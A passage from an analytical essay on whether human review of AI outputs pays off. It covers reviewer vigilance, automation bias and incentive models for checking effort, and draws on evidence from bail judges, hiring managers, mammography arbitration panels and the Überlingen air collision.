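That may be too pessimistic, because the effect seems to come with fewer false alarms. In further experiments, published in 2007, Wolfe's group concluded that rarity makes people want more evidence before they report a target (a stricter criterion) but doesn't change how well they can tell targets from other objects (their sensitivity). In the textbook model with two normal curves, if a reviewer's catch rate drops from 60% to 30% only because her criterion is stricter, her wrong-override rate drops from 0.5% to about 0.04%. The break-even loss is then about $14,000.

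These results may carry over only partly to documents and code. The volunteers were scanning pictures for something they might not notice. An analyst who traces each figure in a brief back to a company filing follows a procedure, and a mismatch is hard to overlook once the two numbers are side by side. The prevalence effect should be weaker for that kind of check, provided she carries out every step. It is a greater worry when a reviewer reads a fluent summary and waits for something to seem odd.

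### Two hours in front of a clock

During the Second World War the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could watch for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test with a blank clock face and a single hand that moved one small step every second. About two dozen times an hour, at irregular intervals, the hand jumped two steps instead. Volunteers watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw it jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each half hour after that. Volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show this decline.

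Psychologists call this fall in performance over a long watch the vigilance decrement. It supports the enforced breaks that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. But a break restores attention without making errors more common, so a rested reviewer still faces the prevalence effect.

Mackworth's volunteers only waited for a faint signal, at a pace the clock set. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions as they scroll past is in much the same position, and Brandwine's account of approvals that get worse with repetition fits the clock test well. The clock test is a weaker guide to how a lawyer will perform when she checks a contract at her own speed with the source documents open, because her job is more active.

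### Trusting the answer on the screen

Most reviewers of AI output see the system's answer before they have formed their own. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on how people use automated aids, much of it from aviation, and described two failures. Complacency is insufficient monitoring of the system, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, which leads people to overlook problems the system has not flagged and to follow wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found both failures in experts as well as novices. They reported that simple practice does not cure complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

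One of the few measured catch rates comes from a mammography experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on keeping people able to take over from AI, cites the inexperienced readers' result as a fall in correct ratings and attributes it to checking under an AI suggestion, but the experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones.

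If these figures are treated as catch rates, beginners caught about 20% of the errors and veterans about 46%, both below the 60% in the worked example. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a highly reliable system's would be, and reviewers might have missed an even larger share of rarer errors. On the other hand, the boundaries between neighbouring categories of suspicion are blurry, so a wrong category is probably harder to recognise than a wrong figure in a brief.

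Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested whether reviewers spot bad answers more easily when the system explains itself, as many organisations hope. They had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals. Some worked without AI, others saw an AI recommendation, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were "19% more likely to align with AI recommendations", especially when they rejected a proposal. The rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw only the recommendation.

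Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a newer version of the study, by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. The proposals were real entries to a social-impact challenge, and the researchers judged evaluators' decisions against the verdicts of an independent expert panel. Evaluators who read the rationales were more likely to follow the AI when it wrongly recommended rejection, and so rejected more ideas that the panel would have advanced. The researchers blame the rationales for "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

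The 2025 version reports that both groups with AI outperformed the evaluators without it, while the newer version reports better decisions only for the group that saw the recommendation without a rationale. In both versions, relying on the AI did not hurt the evaluators who saw only its recommendation. A person who defers to a good system will usually decide well but won't catch its mistakes, which is what a reviewer is employed to do. The published results cover agreement and decision quality but not how often evaluators caught the AI's errors, and some of those "errors" may have been reasonable disagreements with the panel about an unproven idea.

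*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to compare two versions of a prototype that advises people on nurses' shifts. When the advice came with an explanation, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan their decision depended on. They welcomed the explanations, but accepted no more of the advice and felt no more confident in their decisions.

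An organisation could hide the AI's answer from reviewers so that they don't rely on it, as in the ScreenTrustCAD trial. But reviewers who work out every answer independently repeat the whole job, so the AI saves them no time.

### Why a sensible reviewer might stop looking

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argued in 2025 that even a rested and unbiased reviewer has reason to stop looking for errors as AI improves, which could explain a low catch rate. They call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

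It begins with the fact that an employer cannot see how hard a reviewer looks at an output. The employer can see, at least sometimes, whether the final output was right, and so pays for results. Suppose the reviewer receives an amount B for each correct output, and a careful look costs her k in effort, meaning that she would need at least k to think it worth the trouble. If she accepts everything unread, the output is right whenever the AI is right, which happens with probability 1 − p. If she looks, she also corrects a share d of the errors, and the output is right with probability 1 − p(1 − d). Looking therefore raises her chance of being paid by only p·d, and it is worth her while only if

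B·p·d ≥ k, which means B ≥ k/(p·d)

As p shrinks, the pay that meets this condition grows in proportion to 1/p. The table is based on k = $1 and a 60% catch rate for a careful look.

| AI error rate | Least pay per correct output that makes looking worthwhile | Average pay if she accepts everything | Average pay if she looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $16.67 | $15.00 | $16.00 |
| 1% | $166.67 | $165.00 | $166.00 |
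| 0.1% | $1,666.67 | $1,665.00 | $1,666.00 |

In every row, a reviewer earns exactly one dollar more by looking than by not looking, which just repays her effort. At an error rate of 0.1%, the employer has to offer $1,667 per output to create that difference, and a reviewer who never looks still collects nearly all of the $1,667.

No firm would pay this. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon expect a rational manager to instead limit or delay the use of advanced AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. A manager might do any of these even when a person and an AI together would serve the organisation best.

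*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result to every pay rule that depends only on whether outputs turn out to be correct, including bonuses for a high overall score, pay for agreeing with other reviewers, and random spot checks. Spot checks fail because a random sample of a very accurate system's output is nearly all correct, so a lazy reviewer passes them. However, the proven minimum payment rises much more slowly under these rules than under a fixed price per correct output. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, that minimum goes up by half, while the fixed price goes up tenfold. Some of these schemes might therefore keep working at lower error rates than the table suggests, although they too would eventually fail.

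The proof also assumes that pay never drops below zero. If the employer could fine the reviewer for each error she missed, a fine of $1,667 would give her the same motive at an error rate of 0.1%, at no cost in wages. But she would owe an average of 67 cents per output even if she checked every one carefully, so she would want higher wages to cover it, and many people could not pay such a fine.

The result also doesn't apply to a bounty for each real error a reviewer catches, because the bounty depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as on whether the final output was right. At $1,667 per catch, the bounty would cost the employer an average of only $1 per output. But a careful reviewer who handled 100 outputs a day would wait about 17 working days between payments, and long gaps between finds produce the prevalence effect.

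Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the worker's side in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. Their worker chooses whether to do a task herself or hand it to an AI system and, if she hands it over, how much effort to put into checking. Her gain from checking is the chance that the AI failed, times the chance that she notices, times the net value to her of redoing the work, minus the effort. In their illustration, the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If it succeeded 99% of the time, she would have to be 35 times as quick at turning effort into detected errors for even a little checking to be worthwhile to her.

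Huang and colleagues also show that a small difference in checking ability can determine whether a worker checks the AI's output or accepts it unread, even if the worker is neither biased nor careless. If they are right, a few people on a team may find most of the errors while others find almost none, and the team's average catch rate would not show this.

Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe the same incentive when AI and people do different parts of an investment project. Better AI raises the chance that a project succeeds even when the worker shirks, so employers have to pay workers more to make effort worthwhile.

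These models assume that the reviewer knows how reliable the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead assumes that workers misjudge what the AI can do, and argues that this affects how much effort they make. In the condition above, the reviewer acts on the p she believes. If she thinks a system errs once in 50 outputs when it errs once in 1,000, she will check its work for a twentieth of the pay she would need if she knew the true rate. Until she learns that rate, her employer gets more checking than the same pay would otherwise buy.

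The larger gap in the argument is that people also check for reasons unrelated to pay per output, such as conscience, pride and fear of being blamed for a disaster. The Wharton summary says that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but it cites no measurement. In the German screening study, radiologists spent less time on mammograms that software had tagged as normal than on the others, but some of that difference must be because those images were easier to read, so it is weak evidence that they had stopped looking. The models explain why attention might fall but do not show how far it falls in a real workplace.

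### Raising the catch rate

Defenders of review can accept much of this and reply that an organisation can improve its catch rate. The oldest remedy, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, is to seed the work with known errors. Airports have used a version of this for years, called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener if she misses it. Screeners therefore see a "threat" far more often than they otherwise would, and supervisors learn who is missing them.

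The laboratory evidence for the idea is encouraging. In the 2007 experiments, Wolfe's group tried several ways of getting volunteers to report rare targets more readily, and most of them failed. The method that worked was to give volunteers short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they learned after each answer whether it was right. They then continued to report targets more readily through long stretches in which targets were rare and they got no feedback.

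It is much harder to tell whether the method helps screeners catch real bombs, because they encounter too few to measure a catch rate. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, when threat image projection was already in use there. The tests covered whole checkpoints, including body searches, so they don't measure the performance of the X-ray screeners alone. They show that checkpoints using threat image projection can still have a very poor overall catch rate.

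Yin and colleagues would seed errors by replacing a small share s of the AI's answers with wrong ones, without telling the reviewer which, and pay her a bonus b for each one she corrects. Looking is then worthwhile for her when s·b·d ≥ k, a condition that doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate. If one output in twenty is seeded and the other numbers are as in the table, a bonus of about $33 is enough. This costs the employer about $1 per output, whether the system errs once in ten outputs or once in a million. The reviewer works with something like the less reliable system that keeps people engaged, while customers get the reliable one.

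Planted errors are hard to make realistic. Yin and colleagues suggest two sources. An employer can alter correct AI answers, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes that look artificial, or reuse real AI errors that people corrected in the past, which look natural but are limited in number. If a reviewer can recognise the planted errors without checking the work, she can earn the bonus and ignore everything else. If one output in twenty is a planted error and one in a thousand is a real one, about 98% of the wrong outputs she sees are planted, so she will learn to look for whatever the planted errors have in common.

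Planted errors can only be of kinds that someone has imagined. Planting them also mainly affects reviewers' attention and willingness to report. According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A reviewer who lacks the facts to tell that a diagnosis is wrong will miss the error however carefully she looks.

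The evidence for the pay scheme comes from simulation. Yin and colleagues applied it to labelling survey and protein data for statistical estimates, and calculated that it would reach a given precision with about 80% less budget on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data than the alternatives they tried. But the simulated labellers behaved as the model assumes, including having a catch rate equal to their effort. No experiment with real reviewers yet shows that the bonus produces the effort the formula predicts.

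Bastani and Cachon's remedy, according to the Wharton summary, is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know when to check. The arithmetic supports this remedy. In the system that marks 500 of its 10,000 outputs as doubtful, with all ten errors among them, the error rate in the marked outputs is 2%, twenty times the overall rate. The pay needed to make checking worthwhile therefore falls from $1,667 per correct output to about $83, and the employer pays it on only a twentieth of the outputs. The higher error rate among the outputs people read should also weaken the prevalence effect.

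Screening mammography comes closest to this arrangement. Ahuja's summaries of public filings are the opposite case because their confidence scores are uninformative. Marks can also make reviewers miss more of the errors that are left unmarked. This may have happened in the German study. Radiologists there found cancer less often in mammograms tagged as normal than the control group did in mammograms the software had rated the same way. Automation bias would produce such a difference, though the tag may not be the cause.

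At an error rate of 0.1%, with the example's other numbers fixed, raising the reviewer's catch rate can change whether full review is justified only if an error costs between about $6,000 and $20,000. Full review isn't justified below that range even if she catches every error, and it is justified above that range even if she catches only 30%.

If one output in twenty contains a planted error and the reviewer earns a $33 bonus for each one she catches, a check costs a little over $5 instead of $4. If that raises the catch rate from 30% to 60% and wrong overrides stay at 0.5%, the break-even loss falls from $20,000 to about $12,000. If the reviewer was missing errors only because she had become reluctant to object, planted errors would also make her more likely to object to correct outputs, and the break-even loss would fall only from about $14,000 to $12,000.

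## Wrong overrides of accurate systems

Critics who call review harmful, not just wasteful, point to the correct outputs that reviewers reject. They argue that reviewers usually have no relevant information that the system lacks. A very accurate system is therefore right in most disagreements, and most overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one. They conclude that enough overrides leave an organisation with more errors than it would have had without review.

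Suppose the reviewer from the worked example checks 10,000 outputs, ten of which are wrong. She catches 60% of the errors, so she fixes six. She also wrongly overrides 0.5% of the 9,990 correct outputs, which introduces about 50 new errors. Customers receive about 54 wrong outputs, including the four she missed, instead of the ten they would have received without her review.

| Per 10,000 outputs | Error rate 1% | Error rate 0.1% | Error rate 0.1%, reluctant reviewer |
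| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors the system makes | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer fixes | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | 50 | 50 | 4 |
| Errors after review | 90 | 54 | 11 |
| Share of her overrides that were right | 55% | 11% | 43% |

The last column describes a reviewer who has become reluctant to object because errors are rare. Her catch rate is 30% and her wrong-override rate is 0.04%, so she does very little harm or good. People who approve almost everything unread can't also be overruling a great many correct outputs. A critic of review therefore has to argue either that a given reviewer approves too readily or that she overrules too often, or else show that she does both because she can't tell right outputs from wrong ones.

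Counting errors treats a missed error and a wrong override as equally bad. In the example, a wrong override does only 40% as much harm as a missed error, so overrides do more good than harm if more than about 29% of them are right. The reluctant reviewer's overrides are right more often than that, but those of the reviewer who spoils 50 outputs are right far less often.

### The broken-leg test

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas generally did at least as well. A later review by William Grove and Meehl covered 136 such comparisons, and clinicians were more accurate in at most 5% of them, according to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. But Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, somebody who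 knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

The broken leg justifies an override because the formula has no information about it, the person is sure of it, and it almost decides the outcome. In the terms used here, it is very strong private information. A loan officer who marks an applicant down for a missed payment already included in the credit score is not justified, because she is counting the same fact twice.

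A reviewer needs stronger evidence to override a more accurate system. If a wrong override does 40% as much harm as an uncaught error, an override is worth making when the odds that the output is wrong are better than 0.4 to 1. For a system that errs once in 1,000 outputs, the odds start at 1 to 999, so the reviewer's evidence must be about 400 times as likely to turn up when the output is wrong as when it is right. At an error rate of 1%, about 40 times is enough. A plaster cast is strong enough evidence at either error rate, but a feeling that a summary reads oddly is probably too weak at both.

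Meehl's example does not show how often people who are free to override a formula have a fact like the broken leg to justify doing so. Bail courts provide some of the best evidence on this because judges see a recommendation, may ignore it for any reason, and decide thousands of cases with recorded outcomes.

### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Before each hearing, the judge received a report that scored the defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. A points system set the scores from facts such as age, prior arrests and pending charges. The report also listed facts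 that the points system ignored, including the defendant's address, the details of the charge and any warning from a pretrial officer.

By law, the judges could consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. They overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases, releasing 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detaining 12% of those it recommended releasing. Release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detain, so the recommendation still affected their decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) also found that a recommendation can influence bail judges.

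It is hard to tell from court records whether the overrides were mistakes. When a judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm would have detained, the records show what he did next, but when she detains one whom it would have released, nobody learns whether he would have come to court. Judges don't choose whom to release at random, so the behavior of released defendants may not show how the detained ones would have behaved. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved.

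Angelova and colleagues solved this by using the way the court assigned cases. Judges worked in rotation around the clock, so among defendants arrested at the same time and place, chance effectively decided who got a strict judge and who got a lenient one. This meant that all the judges faced the same mix of people. If a judge released everyone with a score below some cutoff, the misconduct rate among those people would be the true rate for the whole group, including those whom stricter judges would have jailed. The method works even if no judge is quite that lenient. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those she released, drew a line through the points and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. This gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for the whole population of defendants and 13.8% for those whom the algorithm recommended releasing. They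 repeated this for a range of cutoffs.

The comparison also had to separate poor judgement from a different attitude to risk. A judge may detain someone against the recommendation because she thinks he is more dangerous than his score implies, which is a disagreement about the facts, or because she is stricter than the people who set the cutoff. So the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 84.5% of defendants with a rule that released the 84.5% with the lowest scores, about 13.8% of whom would have committed misconduct. A higher misconduct rate among the defendants she released would mean she had chosen the wrong people, because a difference in strictness alone would leave the two rates equal.

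On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), about 15% of the usual rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automatic decisions at the same release rates would have prevented around 300 offences a year. They also estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than releasing the same number of defendants at random.

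The 90% figure is fairly robust. It stayed between 87% and 98% under other ways of estimating the algorithm's misconduct rate. The share was 94% when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crime, which a judge might care about more than missed court dates, and 91% when they weighted each offence by its cost to society.

The claim that most judges did no better than chance is much less certain than the claim that most did worse than the algorithm. The estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the data are consistent with anything from about 40% of judges to nearly all of them. It fell to 41% when the researchers left out their adjustment for shift and time, and to 20% when they counted only missed court dates.

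### What the better judges knew

Angelova and colleagues classed a judge as low-skill if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was at least 90%, and as high-skill otherwise. That is a generous definition of high skill, but the defendants released by the high-skill judges, who handled about a fifth of the cases, still misbehaved 1.5 percentage points less often than those the algorithm would have released. Defendants released by the low-skill judges misbehaved 3.5 points more often. These differences in skill tended to persist, with a judge who was one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases being about 0.7 points worse, on average, in the second half.

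The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues and for defendants with similar scores, and they treated the facts that the algorithm used in much the same way. Years of experience and a law degree had no clear effect. Police work was the only background that made a clear difference, with former officers about 25 points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

The weaker and better judges differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were much less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which was a good predictor of misconduct. They gave less weight than the better judges to a charge of violence against an adult, which was a good predictor. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources,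 and less to race and gender.

The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. Sometimes a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while out on release, usually granted by a different judge. Over the next four shifts, a weaker judge's release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while a better judge's barely changed. The extra detentions were mostly of people with low scores and did not detectably reduce the misconduct rate.

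Some of the better judges' advantage may have come from the release conditions they set rather than from better predictions. They set cash bail less often than their colleagues and more often ordered supervision, drug treatment or no contact with a victim. Those conditions could have prevented misconduct that the score had correctly predicted. If so, an algorithm that only recommends release or detention could not have matched them.

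The split suggests letting only some judges override the algorithm. If the high-skill group had kept its discretion and everyone else had followed the algorithm, misconduct would have been about 0.3 points below the algorithm's rate, whereas in practice it was 2.4 points above. Almost all of that improvement comes from stopping the weaker judges from overriding. The true gain from letting the better judges override is probably smaller than 0.3 points, because some of them were merely lucky in the cases used to select the group. A court would also need several years of records to identify them.

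The setting also limits how far the result generalizes. The judges usually decided from the written report before they saw the defendant. Hearings mostly lasted less than five minutes, the prosecutor was almost never there, and defence lawyers added little. A judge in that court had few chances to learn relevant facts missing from the algorithm's data, while a family doctor who has known a patient for twenty years has many more. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

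### Hiring against the test

Managers who override a hiring test show a similar pattern. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could consider or ignore the rating. Half the workers in these jobs were gone within about 99 days, so the researchers judged a hire mainly by how long the person stayed. The test improved hiring by that measure, as workers hired after its introduction stayed about 15% longer, according to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*.

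A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant and passing over a green one, or by hiring a red one ahead of a yellow or green. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when Hoffman and colleagues allowed for the quality of the applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when an interview revealed something useful, those who made more of them should have ended up with better staff. The researchers also looked at output per hour at some of the firms and found no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers.

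This evidence is weaker than the bail study's because nobody assigned managers at random. The firms' records also leave out job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The researchers tried to limit that problem but could not remove it.

### Panels that overruled the software on real cancers

The bail and hiring studies concern predictions about people's behaviour, whereas an override in medicine can concern something already visible, or nearly visible, in an image. A British study published in *Nature Cancer* in March 2026 recorded what experts did when software and a colleague disagreed about a mammogram. The MASAI and AITIC trials were not designed to isolate those decisions.

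British breast screening also uses two readers, and an arbitration panel settles the doubtful cases. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) used the historical records of 50,000 women from two screening centres to compare two schemes. Both kept the first reader's decision, but one used the original second reader and the other used Google's AI in that role. Working in pairs, 22 readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. In the AI scheme, they saw the software's decision and the areas it had marked. Follow-up lasted 39 months, long enough to include interval cancers and those found at the next screening round.

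After arbitration, the AI scheme was non-inferior to two human readers in both sensitivity and specificity, with a 5% margin. The panels had removed many of the software's false alarms, but they had also overruled it on some women who had cancer. Xi and Golden (2026) of Google, which built the software, put the number at 93 in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, and say most of these were cancers found later that were hard to spot at the time. Coast FM's *How AI can identify breast cancer 'better' than a doctor* (2026), a syndicated Sky News report, also gives 93. The study's abstract confirms that the panels overruled the software on interval and next-round cancers but doesn't give a number, so the figure rests on Google's account and the press report.

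A rough calculation suggests that the arbitration panels dismissed more than a fifth of the software's correct alarms. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* describes a companion study of about 116,000 women, in which the software alone flagged 54.1% of the women who turned out to have cancer and cleared 94.3% of those who didn't. The detection rates in that study imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women. At the same rates, the 45,602 women in the arbitration study's final analysis would include nearly 800 with cancer, and the software would have flagged about 425 of them, of whom the panels dismissed 93.

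But the software would also have flagged around 2,550 women without cancer. Only about one alarm in seven was real, so a panel that doubted an alarm was usually right. Even if the panels had cleared every false alarm, they would have spared at most 27 women a needless recall for each cancer they dismissed. Radiologists in the German study, reading mammograms that software had tagged as normal, recalled about 94 healthy women for each cancer they found. By that standard, the British panels spared too few women a recall to justify the cancers they dismissed.

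The panels may not have delayed all 93 diagnoses, though. Some of the tumours were found only at the next screening round, up to three years later, and further tests might have found nothing if the panel had recalled those women at once. Xi and Golden also don't report how many cancers panels dismissed after a human reader had flagged them. Without that figure, the 93 cases are not enough to show that experts distrust software more than they distrust each other.

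Coast FM reports that the researchers often traced the wrong dismissals to confusion about the AI's approach, and Xi and Golden call for better explanations. But written reasons did not improve decisions in Lane and colleagues' experiment, which makes that remedy doubtful. In an article by Dara O'Hare for Imperial College London, Fiona Gilbert, a radiologist and co-author, says she expects the results to guide EDITH, a British trial at 30 sites, on what to do when a person thinks a scan is clear and the software disagrees.

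### Teams measured against their better half

Nielsen's claim that people add negative value rests on more than single studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The average shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

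Whether combining people and AI helped depended on which did better alone. When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. When people did better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. One set of experiments used the same interface and pool of participants for both of the tasks below, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
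| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the hotel task, people had little useful information to add, since guessing would have given about 50% accuracy, and they kept enough of their own wrong opinions to bring the combined accuracy below the AI's. In the bird task, they knew things the AI didn't and seemed to know when to trust themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to defer. That would explain the bail result and why a small group of judges was an exception.

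The results also depended on the task. Combining people and AI reduced performance on decisions, where people picked from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and seemed to improve it on creative tasks such as writing, though that gain (0.19) was not statistically significant. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had reached its answer, did not significantly change the results. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing what the AI proposed. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that people and AI each did the parts they were better at. Their average effect was positive, but three experiments are too few to be conclusive.

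The meta-analysis is a harsh test in that it compares each team with the better of the two partners, which an organisation often can't identify in advance. It also measures average performance, so a person who lowers accuracy slightly but prevents a disaster counts as a failure. Its experiments end in June 2023, and most of the AI systems in them were much weaker than today's.

Later results are mostly similar. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, fifty physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Their median score was 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. The physicians had to question the model themselves and weren't overruling an answer on the screen, so the trial shows a failure to use the model well more than it shows wrong overrides. According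 to Angelova and colleagues, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless they also had the patient's context. Such context is the kind of private information that can justify an override.

As AI systems improve, they will outperform people on more decision tasks. If giving a person the final say continues to lower accuracy on those tasks, its average effect across all such decisions should become more negative, even if no one gets worse at the job.

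### Two aircraft over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing cargo jet were heading towards each other over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Tupolev had 69 people on board, most of them children on a school trip, and the Boeing had two pilots. Both aircraft carried a collision warning system called TCAS. When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

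The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late. He was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and part of his warning equipment was out of service for maintenance. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later its TCAS told the crew to climb, and the Boeing's TCAS told its crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots descended. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

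The Tupolev's pilots had reason to think the controller knew more, since he could see the traffic around them on radar, and they had only seconds to decide. But he didn't know what TCAS had told either crew, and the pilots had no fact of their own showing that the warning was wrong, so the override failed Meehl's broken-leg test. It also did more damage than an ordinary mistake because the other aircraft's manoeuvre depended on the Tupolev climbing. When automated decisions are coordinated, a person who changes one can make the others wrong too.

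In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets nearly hit each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend against a TCAS command to climb. About 100 people were injured. The rules at the time of Überlingen were incomplete and partly contradictory, according to the German investigators, and different authorities gave pilots different guidance on how much weight to give the system. In October 2002 the investigators recommended requiring pilots to obey a TCAS command whatever the controller said. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, rewrote its procedures along those lines in 2003. Controllers must also not try to change an aircraft's flight path once its pilot has reported a TCAS command.

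The new rule lets pilots disregard the command if following it would endanger the aircraft. This exception covers broken-leg cases, such as an engine failure that TCAS can't detect. Pilots can still overrule the system, but no longer because someone on the radio sounds sure.

Überlingen is famous because an override ended in disaster, and one disaster can't show how often overrides go wrong. A crew that rightly ignored a mistaken warning would have landed safely and attracted much less notice. The case is useful mainly because it shows how an override can cause an accident, and that a profession with a strong tradition of human command decided to limit that command.

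### How accurate was the bail score?

A defender of review can object that this evidence comes from systems that aren't very accurate. About 14% of the defendants whom the bail algorithm recommended releasing, and whom judges released, later committed misconduct. A more sophisticated algorithm that Angelova and colleagues tried did only 0.4 points better. Google's mammography software missed nearly half of the cancers that surfaced within 39 months. None of these systems is right 99.9% of the time, so they may be weak evidence about reviewing one that is.

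The objection weakens the case for relying on reviewers' own judgement to correct a system. A weak system leaves reviewers plenty of errors to find, and most of the judges still did worse than the score. Suppose a reviewer's hunch is five times as likely to arise when an output is wrong as when it is right. If the system errs 14% of the time, the hunch is correct about 45% of the time. If the system errs once in 1,000 outputs, the hunch is correct only about once in 200 times, so an equally skilled reviewer does far more damage by overruling the better system.

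Wrong overrides should be much rarer when a reviewer can check the system's output than when she relies on an impression. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will come to court in March, so if she disagrees with a score that predicts it, she is setting her own forecast against the system's. A lawyer who doubts a citation can open the case. If the case doesn't support the point, she has strong enough evidence to override almost any system, and if it does, she has no reason to change anything. She will still misread a case now and then.

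None of these studies measured how often people who check outputs against a source spoil correct ones, and whether review is harmful depends on that rate. At an error rate of 0.1%, with a 60% catch rate and the example's losses, even free review does more good than harm only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about one correct output in 670.

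## Review as protection from blame

Organisations often keep a reviewer who catches few errors and spoils some correct outputs. Critics attribute this to how blame is assigned when something goes wrong. Their argument has three premises.

1. An organisation that drops review exposes itself to lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, even if the review was catching nothing.
2. The reviewer has too little time, information or authority to change the outcome.
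3. When the system does harm, the reviewer takes the blame, or the organisation presents her signature as proof that it took care.

They conclude that this kind of review is liability theatre and that the organisation should end it.

To add the first premise to the worked example, suppose a signature saves the organisation an amount S in expected legal costs, and courts and regulators look only at whether somebody signed. Before counting S, a careful check loses $5.40 per output at an error rate of 0.1%, while a one-second click costs a cent or two. Both save S, so the organisation does better with the click, whatever S is. It has a reason to pay for careful checks only if its protection depends on someone having examined the output and is worth more than $5.40.

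### Blame without control

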